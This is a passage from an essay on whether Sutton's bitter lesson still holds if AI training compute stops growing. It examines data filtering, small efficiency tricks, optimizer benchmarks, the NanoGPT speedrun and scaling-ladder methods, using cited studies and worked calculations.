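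Most of that faster growth has come from spending rather than from the falling prices in Sutton's premise. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying those two rates gives roughly the fivefold growth. In a price-rate plateau, Sutton's premise would still be true, but his advice would take decades to produce better results, as it did in chess.

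Sutton has another argument that doesn't depend on growth in compute. He thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers who try to write down how people think about space or objects will never finish, and should instead build methods that discover such things. If he is right, some hand-built knowledge will fail even if compute stops growing, as long as there is enough compute for learning to work.

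### Unfiltered text and the crossing point

Data filtering is a good test of the rule because developers currently do it and researchers have measured its crossing point. Developers take most of their training text from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and discard most of the archive's text. They use rules and small classifiers to remove spam, boilerplate and pages in the wrong language. These filters rely on human judgments about which text is worth training on.

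Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether filtering still helps when compute is plentiful. They compared datasets by the lowest loss that anyone could get from them at any cost:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\star}(D) = \min_{M,N}\ \ell(D, M, N)$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $M$ the number of parameters, $N$ the number of training steps and $\ell$ the loss. The formula does not penalise a run for using more compute.

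They couldn't train on all of Common Crawl, so they drew random pools of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and filtered the pools. This kept the filtered and unfiltered texts in their usual proportions. On the smallest pool, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions:

| Filter | What it removes | Text left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with fewer than two very common English words, such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
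| Repetition | Pages with many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier does not score as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | All of the above, plus pages that fail similar tests | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | All of the above, plus duplicates and pages that a quality classifier scores low | 2.1% |

The models had 15 million to 7 billion parameters, and longer training runs repeated the same text many times. Mohri and colleagues measured loss on three other collections: general web text, educational pages and machine-written texts. These collections are much cleaner than raw Common Crawl, so the test was fair to the filters.

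The unfiltered pool gave the worst results of all six datasets with little compute, but the best with enough. Models of 330 million parameters or more did better when trained on unfiltered text, given enough training. For the 15-million-parameter model, most of the filters seemed likely to stay ahead however long it trained.

Even adding junk text on purpose did little lasting harm. Mohri and colleagues added pages with their words shuffled into random order. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with these pages than without them, even when the shuffled text was several times as long as the original pool. Shuffled pages still carry information about which words occur together, since a shuffled page about France still puts "Paris" near "France". Strings of made-up words carry no such information, and they hurt small models but mattered less as models grew.

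Why would size matter so much? A large model may be able to keep what it learns from bad text separate from what it learns from good text. Mohri and colleagues prove that this happens in a much simpler, linear model. Suppose the data contain $\rho$ separate patterns and the model can represent only $r$ of them. Its smallest possible error is

$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho}\sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}$$

where $\sigma_j$ measures how much the $j$-th pattern contributes, from the largest to the smallest. If $r$ is smaller than $\rho$, the model loses the weaker patterns, and junk can crowd out useful ones. If $r$ is at least $\rho$, the sum is zero and the junk costs nothing. A language model is far more complicated, so this is only an illustration, but it fits the results.

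The crossing point also depends on the amount of text. On the smallest pool, a one-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the raw text to beat the best result from RefinedWeb. It needed about three passes on a pool of 2 billion tokens and about ten on a pool of 10 billion. At six operations per parameter per token, those runs take roughly $4 \times 10^{18}$, $4 \times 10^{19}$ and $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, so fifteen times as much text required 150 times as much compute.

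Even the largest of these figures equals only about three weeks of computation on one H100 chip running at 30% of its top speed. A group with just 10 billion tokens of raw web text may therefore already do best without a filter. The advice is premature for developers who can draw on the whole web, because they have so much text relative to their compute.

Mohri and colleagues extrapolated to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes over the data. Both put the crossing point near $10^{30}$ FLOP. The agreement is reassuring, but the two methods imply very different training runs. Working backwards from $10^{30}$ FLOP gives a model with about 17 trillion parameters and some 40 passes over the pool for the first method, and a model about ten times larger with four passes for the second.

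The projection also extends to a pool 24,000 times larger than any tested, and RefinedWeb is the only filtered dataset it compares with raw text. All the models were dense Transformers trained without machine-written text. If such text adds useful tokens to the filtered side, the crossing point moves further away. A tenfold error in either direction would not be surprising.

### How long the wait would be

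Mohri and colleagues put the largest pretraining runs near $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and Epoch AI gives the same figure for xAI's Grok 4, the largest run it knew of in mid-2026. Reaching $10^{30}$ therefore takes a 2,000-fold increase. If compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, the wait for an increase of $R$ is

$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

For $R = 2{,}000$, the numerator is 7.6, and the answer then depends on the growth rate. Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models* found that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1 times a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. In *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025), Vladimir Nesov assumes that compute grows 1.4 times a year when budgets are flat, which is the rate at which it has been getting cheaper.

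| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Wait for a 2,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | Frontier language models since 2020 | 4.7 years |
| 4.1× | Notable models, 2010–2024 | 5.4 years |
| 1.49× | Performance per dollar of AI chips since 2023 | 19 years |
| 1.4× | Nesov's rate for flat budgets | 23 years |
| 1.3× | Performance per dollar of AI supercomputers | 29 years |
| 1× | No growth | Never |

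Commenters on Nesov's post argued that growth of 1.4 times a year was too low. One expected chip production to keep growing by a factor of 1.3 a year and chips to improve by a factor of 1.2, which together give about 1.55. Nesov reached the same figure by assuming spending would rise 10% a year, and both thought it plausible for 2028 to 2045. At that rate, the wait would be about 17 years. Nesov also calculated that removing the avoidable profit margins on chips would give a one-time saving of at most 2.8 years.

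The starting point may be out of date too. Nesov estimates that the data centre OpenAI planned to use in Abilene, Texas, would have enough chips in 2026 to pretrain a model with $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. From there the remaining increase is only 250-fold, which would take about four years if compute grew 4.1-fold a year and about 16 years if it grew 1.4-fold a year.

Errors in estimating the crossing point matter much more when growth is slow. If the true figure is $10^{31}$ instead of $10^{30}$, the wait lengthens by 1.6 years if compute grows at the historical rate, but by almost seven years if it grows by a factor of 1.4 a year. A researcher who bets on a distant crossing point can be wrong by a factor of ten and still recover during fast growth, but in a price-rate plateau the same mistake could use up a good part of a career.

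"Do not filter" is currently wrong advice for a frontier run, and Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to stay important wherever compute is the bottleneck. How long the advice stays wrong depends on compute growth. If growth will make filtering unnecessary in five years, a team that spends a year on a better filter gets perhaps four years of use from it, so a modest gain may not justify the work. If compute stops growing before then, filtering stays useful for as long as the plateau lasts, and work on filters becomes more worthwhile.

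In a frontier-run plateau, that work would also get easier, because laboratories could compare filters at full scale more often.

### Filtering on a fixed budget

In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to a plateau. With the total number of training tokens fixed, they compared one pass over RefinedWeb with ten passes over DCLM-Baseline, the tenth of RefinedWeb that a classifier rated best.

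Ten passes over the better text gave higher scores on a set of 22 tasks, in training runs of several sizes. The largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens, which takes about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. A frontier run uses tens of thousands of times more compute, so the result may not hold at that scale.

Repetition worked only with more weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training. This counteracts models' tendency to memorise text they see many times. After ten passes over a smaller sample of the filtered text, the largest model scored 0.489 with the usual amount of weight decay and 0.523 with twice as much. New text of the same quality was still better, at 0.550. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay with roughly the square root of the number of passes.

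Developers commonly remove duplicate pages before training, but this can make models worse when the training budget is fixed. With 7-billion-parameter models and 138 billion training tokens, training on a random sample of DCLM-Baseline gave a score of 44.4. Removing near-duplicates from the whole collection before sampling lowered the score to 41.7. Pages that appear in many copies tend to be better than average, and sampling after deduplication picks fewer of them. Choosing single copies of the best pages, judged by both a quality classifier and the number of copies, raised the score to 46.1. In a separate test at a larger size, the deduplicated text did slightly better after ten passes on one measure but not on another.

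These results are compatible with those of Mohri and colleagues, because Fang and colleagues compared datasets at the same compute, while Mohri and colleagues increased compute until they had extracted as much as they could from the data. Fang and colleagues expect that heavily repeated DCLM-Baseline would perform worse than RefinedWeb if data became much scarcer than compute. The different measures may also explain some of the disagreement, since a quality classifier can raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on good text.

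If compute stops growing, the practical question is how to filter data for a fixed compute budget. Bigger runs need more text than strict filters leave, which is one of the main reasons for loosening filters. DCLM-Baseline, for example, contains about 3.8 trillion tokens, too few for a trillion-parameter model under Chinchilla scaling, even with some repetition. A plateau removes this reason because the shortage stops getting worse when runs stop growing.

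### Does a plateau refute the lesson?

Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* argues that, because energy and data are limited, AI will need efficiency and algorithmic cleverness to get much better. A reader replied that looking for better learning algorithms is "in no way a refutation of the Bitter Lesson". The reader has a point, because Sutton contrasts general methods with hand-built knowledge, and a general method can save compute, as the Transformer did. If compute stopped growing, researchers who found another general method that saves compute would be following Sutton's advice, and their method would probably do even better if growth resumed.

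Most improvements at fixed compute probably keep their value as compute grows, as the smaller changes to the Transformer seem to. Filtering seems to be an exception, because it helps at today's compute but would do harm beyond the crossing point. The reply that the lesson is about the long run doesn't help a researcher decide whether to build a filter when no larger training run is coming.

Human knowledge and general methods are also hard to separate in practice. The quality filter in DCLM-Baseline is a small classifier trained on examples that people choose. A laboratory could replace it with a larger model that judges each page, which would use more compute and fewer hand-written rules. So researchers could apply Sutton's preference for learning to the filter itself, even if compute stopped growing.

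Hand-built knowledge can be wrong even if compute stops growing. At every level of compute that Mohri and colleagues tested, at least two other datasets gave better results than the one made with the repetition filter. The filter would be a poor choice with or without growth, even though it's reasonable to think that models learn little from pages with a lot of repeated text. The rule about duplicates also sounded sensible, but following it lowered the scores of Fang and colleagues' models by nearly three points. Researchers who stop waiting for more compute still need to test their beliefs about data.

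### Hooker's case against scaling

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, raises a different objection. She argues that extra compute has become a less reliable way to improve models, even when it is available. Hooker (2024) asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, and she goes further in a later paper, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, summarises the later paper's main evidence. Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the older Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. Over two years of submissions to a public leaderboard, small models regularly overtook larger, older ones.

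These comparisons show that methods and data improved, but they are weak evidence about the value of compute, because the small models are newer and a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on enough text. A fairer test holds the methods fixed. When Whitfill and colleagues compared models within each of two families, those trained with more compute could still complete longer tasks, though the gains flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute. Epoch AI also concludes that more compute, power and data have consistently led to better performance. The evidence suggests that more compute still improves performance, but not that it helps as much as it used to.

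Hooker's argument about prediction is better supported. She argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, and that the results on actual tasks are murky. Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. They also found that small changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Developers care about tasks, so any crossing point measured in loss, including the one for unfiltered text, is weaker evidence for them. Larger models may still improve on tasks, because performance can rise without following a formula.

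If Hooker is right, researchers should put more effort into algorithms and data now, without waiting for compute to stop growing. The advice for when compute stops growing is similar, but a laboratory should use its existing compute differently in the two situations. If more compute no longer improved results, a laboratory should shrink its largest training run and use the freed compute elsewhere. If more compute would still improve results but growth had stopped, shrinking that run would make results worse, and the laboratory would have more reason to make the run itself more efficient.

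## Discounting clever tricks with small gains

Most improvements to training efficiency are small. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that frontier developers frequently find improvements worth about 1.2×, sometimes 2×, and once in a while 10× (quoted in Byrnes 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*).

Researchers have three reasons to skip clever tricks with small gains. More compute will soon bring the same improvement, many tricks stop working in larger models, and every trick makes the training code harder to maintain. If compute stopped growing, the first reason would no longer apply. The second would be weaker, because it would be easier to find out whether a trick works at the model size that matters, but each trick would still make the code harder to maintain.

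### What a small gain is worth in waiting time

The formula for the wait until unfiltered text does better also gives the time that compute growth alone takes to match a small gain from a trick. That time is short while compute grows at its historical rate of 4.1× a year, and about four times as long at Nesov's flat-budget rate of 1.4× a year.

| Gain from a trick | Equivalent wait at 4.1× a year | Equivalent wait at 1.4× a year |
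|---|---|---|
| 1.01× | 3 days | 11 days |
| 1.1× | 25 days | 103 days |
| 1.2× | 47 days | 198 days |
| 1.3× | 68 days | 285 days |
| 2× | 179 days | 752 days |

With no growth at all, no wait is long enough.

If a team delays a run by three months to develop a trick worth 1.3×, it would have gained more at the historical rate by waiting for chips, because compute would have grown 1.4-fold in that time. If compute grows only 1.4× a year, three months of waiting adds just 9%, far less than the trick does.

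This comparison is fair only if the laboratory has to choose between the trick and more compute. Often it can have both, and then a trick that works at every scale keeps it 68 days ahead of where it would otherwise be for as long as growth continues. This is presumably why frontier developers still collect 1.2× gains. The rule makes most sense when work on a trick delays a training run or occupies people who could be getting a bigger cluster to work.

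Getting bigger clusters to work takes a lot of people. Byrnes imagines a company that runs its chips at 60% of their top speed. It buys more chips, new communication problems cut that to 40%, and it needs brilliant engineering to get back to 60%. If compute stopped growing, there would be less of this work, so some of those engineers could work on tricks instead.

Small gains would also make up more of the total progress. Byrnes guesses that all the improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer, come to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. That is easy to overlook when compute grows fourfold a year, but in a price-rate plateau it would about match the hardware's contribution. Byrnes has never trained a language model and wrote the post quickly, so the figure is rough. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets a higher rate, about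 1.6× a year, for models the size of GPT-2.

A 1.3× gain is still small. Based on the slope that Whitfill and colleagues measured, it would let an AI agent complete tasks that are about 12% longer.

### Better optimizers and bigger models

Optimizers are a good place to check whether tricks last, because researchers have proposed so many. An optimizer is the rule that turns measured errors into changes to a model's parameters. AdamW has been the standard for years, and many papers report alternatives that are 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

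Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten of these rivals. They trained models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times as much text as Chinchilla scaling recommends. They tuned each optimizer separately, changing one hyperparameter at a time until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. This took too much compute for the largest models, so they predicted the best settings from the smaller models and tested only about three optimizers.

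To measure a speed-up, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at each model size and calculated how many tokens AdamW would have needed to match the other optimizer's loss. No optimizer reached a 2× speed-up. The best speed-up was about 1.4× at 130 million parameters, about 1.3× at the next two sizes, and only 1.1× at 1.2 billion. At that size the gain no longer showed up in benchmark scores, which averaged 67.15 for AdamW and 66.98 for Muon, one of the strongest alternatives. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

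Even the 1.1× gain may be an overestimate. Wen and colleagues measured it in tokens instead of time, and optimizers like Muon do up to about 10% more work per step, which could cancel the whole gain.

Much of the gap between these results and those in the earlier papers comes from weak baselines. Many of the earlier baselines used AdamW with settings copied from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing one of those settings, the learning rate, could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. So some of the tricks never gave a 2× speedup over well-tuned AdamW, even in small models.

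But Muon has done better in practice than the prediction for 7 billion parameters suggests. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two much larger Chinese models, adopted it or a variant. This doesn't show how large the gain was, but developers who pay for runs of that size have good reason to test an optimizer first. The prediction was extrapolated from 16 small runs, so it isn't strong evidence against their choice.

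The amount of training text matters as well as the size of the model. For a given model, the gains from Muon and similar optimizers grew with more text. Muon was the best of them with relatively little text, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times the Chinchilla amount. A laboratory therefore needs to know how an optimizer performs at its own combination of model size and amount of text, which would stay fixed if compute stopped growing.

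### A fixed target

Training a model with 1.2 billion parameters takes about 85 times as much compute as training one with 130 million, if the ratio of text to parameters stays the same. At the historical growth rate, compute increases by that much in just over three years. A laboratory whose runs started at the bottom of Wen and colleagues' range and grew at that rate would have lost most of the benefit of a new optimizer in that time. If its runs had stayed the same size, it would have kept the full gain, even though the gain is smaller in larger models.

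Full-size tests become practical in a frontier-run plateau. Even in a total plateau, a laboratory can use its last frontier run as a baseline with no extra compute. If it adds five tricks to the next run and the loss falls, it knows that the bundle worked, but not which tricks helped.

Small gains are hard to detect by comparing a single pair of runs. With the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for modern Transformers, a 1.1× gain lowers the reducible loss by less than 1%, which ordinary variation between runs could hide. A plateau in compute makes it easier to choose the right scale for tests, but it doesn't reduce this variation.

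### Are some tricks independent of compute?

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tried to sort tricks in advance into compute-independent and compute-dependent advances. Gundlach and colleagues call the first kind scale-invariant. The second kind help little or even do harm at low compute but bring large gains at high compute.

The researchers first estimated gains from published results. They then trained small GPT-2-style models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They measured compute-equivalent gains by comparing how many steps the plain and modified models took to reach the same loss.

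Two of the tested tricks change which information the model uses. Multi-query attention shares part of the attention calculation to save memory, and sparse attention lets each token draw on only some of the earlier tokens. FlashAttention does the same calculation as standard attention but moves data around the chip more efficiently. Layer normalization rescales the signals inside the network.

| Method | Their classification | Estimate from published results | Measured, 50 million parameters | Measured, 110 million parameters |
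|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encodings | Independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The last three together | Independent | not estimated | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sanderson and colleagues see these results as support for their classification. The compute-dependent methods hurt the smaller model and barely hurt the larger one, while the compute-independent methods helped both. But the combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend continued, these methods would be useless well before models reached frontier size, yet developers of large models still use all three.

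The measurements are probably too noisy to show a trend. FlashAttention doesn't change what the model calculates, so its 1.06× gain in the smaller model must be almost entirely chance. Some of the figures also conflict. At the larger size, the model with sparse attention reached a lower loss than the plain model (3.418 against 3.542), so by the paper's definition its gain should be at least 1, not 0.96. The runs were also short compared with the roughly 600,000 steps it takes to fully train a full-size model of this kind, and Wen and colleagues found that early comparisons between optimizers are often misleading.

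Sanderson and colleagues conclude that language models would keep improving if compute stopped growing tomorrow. Their experiments partly support this, because three simple tricks together saved nearly half the compute in the larger model. But frontier developers already use those tricks, so they would have to find new ones to keep improving their models.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

People have been publicly competing to find new tricks since May 2024 in the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants all use eight H100 chips to train a language model until its loss on a sample of web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest time wins. The first program, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, reproduced the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 45 minutes. In October 2026, Herman Brunborg reported a time of 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster.

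| Change | Time before | Time after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate and rotary encodings | 45 min | 31.4 min | 1.4× |
| Muon optimizer | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 1.3× |
| New activation function and other changes to the network | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | 1.5× |
| FlexAttention, a library for faster attention | 7.2 min | 5.0 min | 1.4× |
| Seventy records in a row from 2025 on | 180.8 s | 67.6 s | 2.7× |
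| One record combining many changes | 67.6 s | 39.9 s | 1.7× |
| Hints from a table of word sequences | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | 6.0× |

The early figures come from the project's own description, as reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*. The later ones come from Brunborg's *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026).

The seventy records are the clearest case against discounting small gains. More than half of them cut the time by 1% or less, and only two cut it by more than 4%. At the historical growth rate, a 1% gain is worth less than three days of waiting, so a researcher who followed the rule would have dismissed nearly all of them. Together they are worth more than eight months of waiting at that rate, and almost three years at 1.4× a year. They also came after progress had seemed to stop. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three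 minutes from January to July 2025, with a long list of optimizations already in place, before falling again.

Most of the progress didn't require deep ideas. METR (2026) classified the 77 records set by 36 contributors up to March 2026, which together made training 31 times faster. Changes that METR rated shallow or moderate, such as upgrading a library or adapting a known method, account for about 21×. Since speed-ups multiply, the deeper ideas account for about 1.5×. Ideas taken directly from existing papers and libraries account for 6.7×. A laboratory whose compute has stopped growing might similarly find that much of what it needs has already been published.

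The last row of the table shows the risk of focusing only on small gains. Brunborg's idea saved more time than all the other records since January 2025 combined. The chips' host computers had been mostly idle, so Brunborg used them to build a lookup table of which tokens usually follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model gets the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Contestants focused on saving tenths of a second could have missed this idea, and researchers on a plateau could make the same mistake.

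### What carried over to larger models

Several of the contest's tricks worked in bigger models. In October 2024, when the speedrun code was about three and a half times as fast as the original, contributors scaled it up to 1.5 billion parameters. Training this larger model to match the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, cost $233. Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. Most of the gain therefore remained at twelve times the size, although the comparisons at the two sizes use different measures of performance.

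Gundlach also finds similar gains at 124 million, 350 million and 1.5 billion parameters, with slightly larger gains in the smallest models. In the contest's 350-million-parameter division, most of the progress came at once, when someone applied the smaller model's tricks. Almost all of the speed-up across the contest came from doing fewer operations rather than using the chips better, so the tricks are more likely to work on other hardware.

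Karpathy has since built a larger training program called nanochat. In a January 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy says that many of its recent improvements came from the speedrun. After three hours of training, for about $73, its model outscores the original GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. OpenAI paid roughly $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Cheaper hardware and better data explain a lot of that difference. But nanochat's training run is over a hundred times as long as the speedruns of that time, so the tricks evidently help outside the contest too.

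### What complexity costs

The speedrun's history also shows why researchers dislike tricks. In November 2024, contributors saved 10% by giving the model separate large sets of parameters for reading and predicting tokens, which had shared one set. Much later, someone merged the two sets again, made a smaller change alongside, and saved 2.5%. Two records after that, a contributor kept them merged for two thirds of the run and then separated them, as part of another 2.4% saving. Each change helped at the time, but later tricks changed whether it was better to share the parameters.

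As researchers add more tricks, they have more interactions between tricks to retest, and the combined gain tends to be smaller than the product of the individual gains. Mistakes also become harder to spot. METR reports that the speedrun code silently ignored one of its settings for months before an AI agent noticed.

Nanochat's maintainers reject some changes even though they bring gains. According to the project's documentation on Mintlify, a change must work in models of different depths, keep the code clean and not be "too esoteric or hacky", and a change that makes one model faster can fail all three requirements.

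A plateau doesn't make tricks any easier to build or maintain, but it may give a laboratory longer to benefit from them. Byrnes notes that many optimizations are specific to one combination of hardware and model size, so engineers have to redo them whenever the setup changes. If the setup stayed the same, the optimizations would remain useful, but engineers would eventually run out of gains to find, because chips can't be busy more than 100% of the time. In a price-rate plateau, new chips would keep arriving, so engineers would still have to redo some of the work.

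Growth can also make tricks more profitable. A 1.1× efficiency gain saves about 9% of the cost of a run, which is a larger sum each year if budgets are growing. So even today, engineering cost is a weak reason to skip a trick that works at every scale and needs little upkeep.

### Tricks that only fit the benchmark

Someone who took all this as advice to collect every small gain could make the opposite mistake. The record-setting speedrun in early 2025 trained on 0.73 billion tokens, using about $5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, or roughly a billionth of the compute of the largest pretraining runs. If frontier compute stopped growing, those runs would still be just as different from the speedrun.

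Keller Jordan, who started the contest, agrees that some of its tricks are unlikely to scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. Jordan's example is capping the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. But the contestants borrowed that trick from Google's Gemma 2 models, which are much larger than theirs, so even an expert's guess about what will scale can be doubtful. Gundlach also mentions tricks that work only at one particular size, such as a special adjustment to the learning rate. Their gains don't rise or fall steadily with scale, so they would be hard to predict from a trend.

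Two other records were tailored to the contest's data and would not help much in a different project. One saved 0.6% by matching a limit in the code to the usual number of documents in a batch of that data. The other saved 0.4% by ruling out impossible continuations when measuring the final loss.

Brunborg's hints may be a much larger example. The table draws on about 50 times as much text as the early 2025 record trained on, and some of that text also appears in the test sample, including parts of *Moby-Dick*. The loss on these passages falls from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2, although most of the total gain comes from ordinary phrases. A frontier model would probably need the hints less, because it trains on far more text and can memorise more of it. The hints might still help with passages too rare for it to learn.

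Contests can exaggerate the gains from good ideas such as Muon. In *modded nanogpt remixed*, a reorganised version of the speedrun code, a tuned baseline takes 10 minutes 15 seconds with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, and 6 minutes 7 seconds with Muon, a speed-up of 1.7×. In Wen and colleagues' more careful comparison, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models of nearly the same size. Gundlach sees a similar gap for algorithms in general. The speedrun's rate of progress implies a gain of 6.8× between 2019 and 2023, compared with 2.85× in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Gundlach suspects that part of the difference comes from over-optimization for the benchmark and from inventions that the experiments missed.

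To guard against luck, the contest requires enough runs to show, with less than a 1% chance of error, that the code's average loss meets the target. But if contestants try a hundred changes that fall just short, one may still pass by chance, and the public log doesn't include failed attempts. Contestants have also set nearly a hundred records on the same test sample. More runs on that sample would make the times more certain, but wouldn't show whether a trick works on other text or in a larger model.

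## Judging an idea by how its gain changes with scale

A change that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one. Developers check for this with a scaling ladder, a series of increasingly large models on which they test a change before the frontier run. The ladder shows how much compute the change saves at each size, and whether the saving grows or shrinks. When runs get larger every year, even a small saving is attractive if it grows with scale. If runs stopped growing, the trend would matter only up to the size of the next run.

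### How a scaling ladder works

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one ladder in detail. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. Before training it, the researchers tested changes on models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, as follows:

1. They train the unchanged baseline at each size. All the models have the same ratio of width to depth, and in any one test they all train on the same number of tokens per active parameter.
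2. They fit a curve to the baseline's losses, $L_{\text{base}}(C) = aC^{b} + c$. Here $C$ is compute, $a$ is positive, $b$ is negative and $c$ is the floor that the loss approaches.
3. They train the models again with the change, and record the loss $L$ that each one reaches with compute $C$.
4. They work out how much compute the baseline would have needed to reach $L$, and divide it by the compute that the changed model used:

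$$\text{CE}(C, L) = \frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{L-c}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

5. They accept the change if this ratio is reliably above 1 across the sizes, and if the change doesn't make training unstable or hurt the model on other tests.

The ratio, which Reflection calls compute efficiency, is a compute-equivalent gain. The researchers could distinguish a real change from chance only when the ratio moved by more than 5%. This standard is demanding because a 5% gain barely changes the loss.

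Models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters gave little signal, so the useful part of the ladder runs from 0.5 billion to 6 billion. With a fixed ratio of text to parameters, compute rises with the square of model size, so this range covers about a 144-fold increase in compute. That fits only three model sizes spaced tenfold apart in compute. At the same ratio, Beam's full size would take about 15 times as much compute as the 6 billion model.

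Small models also train on less text, which can make a test misleading. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, but only 13.7 trillion were unique, and it went through its code data 2.3 times on average. A small model drawing on the same collection would rarely repeat a page. A very strict filter would look too good on the ladder, because the small models would never run out of good text. To prevent this, Reflection AI shrank the collection in proportion to each model's training length. A model trained on a tenth as many tokens drew on a tenth of the text, so it repeated each source about as often as Beam would.

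From time to time, the researchers combined many changes and trained a model at the next size up. If the loss matched the projection, the result became the new baseline. They also set the learning rate at each size with a formula fitted on the smaller models. Beam's final loss matched the prediction, which is good evidence for the recipe as a whole. It is weaker evidence for any single change, because nobody trained a full-size Beam without that change.

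### Two made-up ideas

Suppose a lab can use only one of two ideas, P and Q. It tests both at three model sizes, and the last two rows of the table extrapolate the trend.

| Compute, relative to the smallest model | Gain from P | Gain from Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20× | 0.95× |
| 10 | 1.20× | 1.02× |
| 100 | 1.20× | 1.09× |
| 1,000 (projected) | 1.20× | 1.16× |
| 10,000 (projected) | 1.20× | 1.23× |

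A researcher who favours ideas whose gains grow with scale would choose Q. If the trend holds, Q overtakes P at about 37 times the compute of the largest test, so Q is the right choice if compute goes two steps beyond the ladder but the wrong one if it stops after one.

Suppose the next frontier run is one step above the ladder. P is better for that run, but if compute grows 4.1-fold a year, runs pass the crossing point about 11 months later, and the other idea becomes better. If compute grows 1.4-fold a year, reaching that point takes almost four years. If compute doesn't grow, runs never reach it, and a laboratory that chose the other idea saves 14% of its compute on every run when P would have saved 17%.

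Three percentage points is a small loss, but the habit does more damage when Q is still harmful at the size of the planned run, or when researchers spend months developing Q and leave P untried because its gain is flat. Gundlach and colleagues found that most single changes to a Transformer have flat gains.

Reflection's rule would favour P, because Q hurts the smallest model, has no measurable effect on the next one and passes the 5% threshold only on the largest. Researchers can therefore measure a trend without relying on it.

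The projection for Q is also less certain than the table suggests. Suppose the 5% threshold represents two standard deviations and the trend is a straight line. Q's projected gain is then 1.16 ± 0.04 after one step and 1.23 ± 0.06 after two (± one standard deviation). Q has about a one-in-six chance of being the better choice after one step, and about a 70% chance after two. Even a laboratory that knew when its compute would stop growing could easily choose the wrong idea.

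### Flat and rising gains in real models

Some researchers openly put performance at large compute first. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare ways of training language models by reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics problems. They described each method's success rate $R$ on unseen problems with an S-shaped curve:

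$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate before training, and $A$ is the ceiling that the method approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the method has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. When building their recipe, the researchers chose the option with the higher ceiling where they could, and considered efficiency second.

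That choice can be wrong for a short run. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per problem instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, and larger batches had a similar effect. A laboratory whose run ends before the curves cross would do better with shorter answers and smaller batches. Ceilings are also hard to estimate. Three runs of the same recipe gave a margin of error of 0.02, so Khatri and colleagues could not have told apart two methods whose ceilings differed by 0.01.

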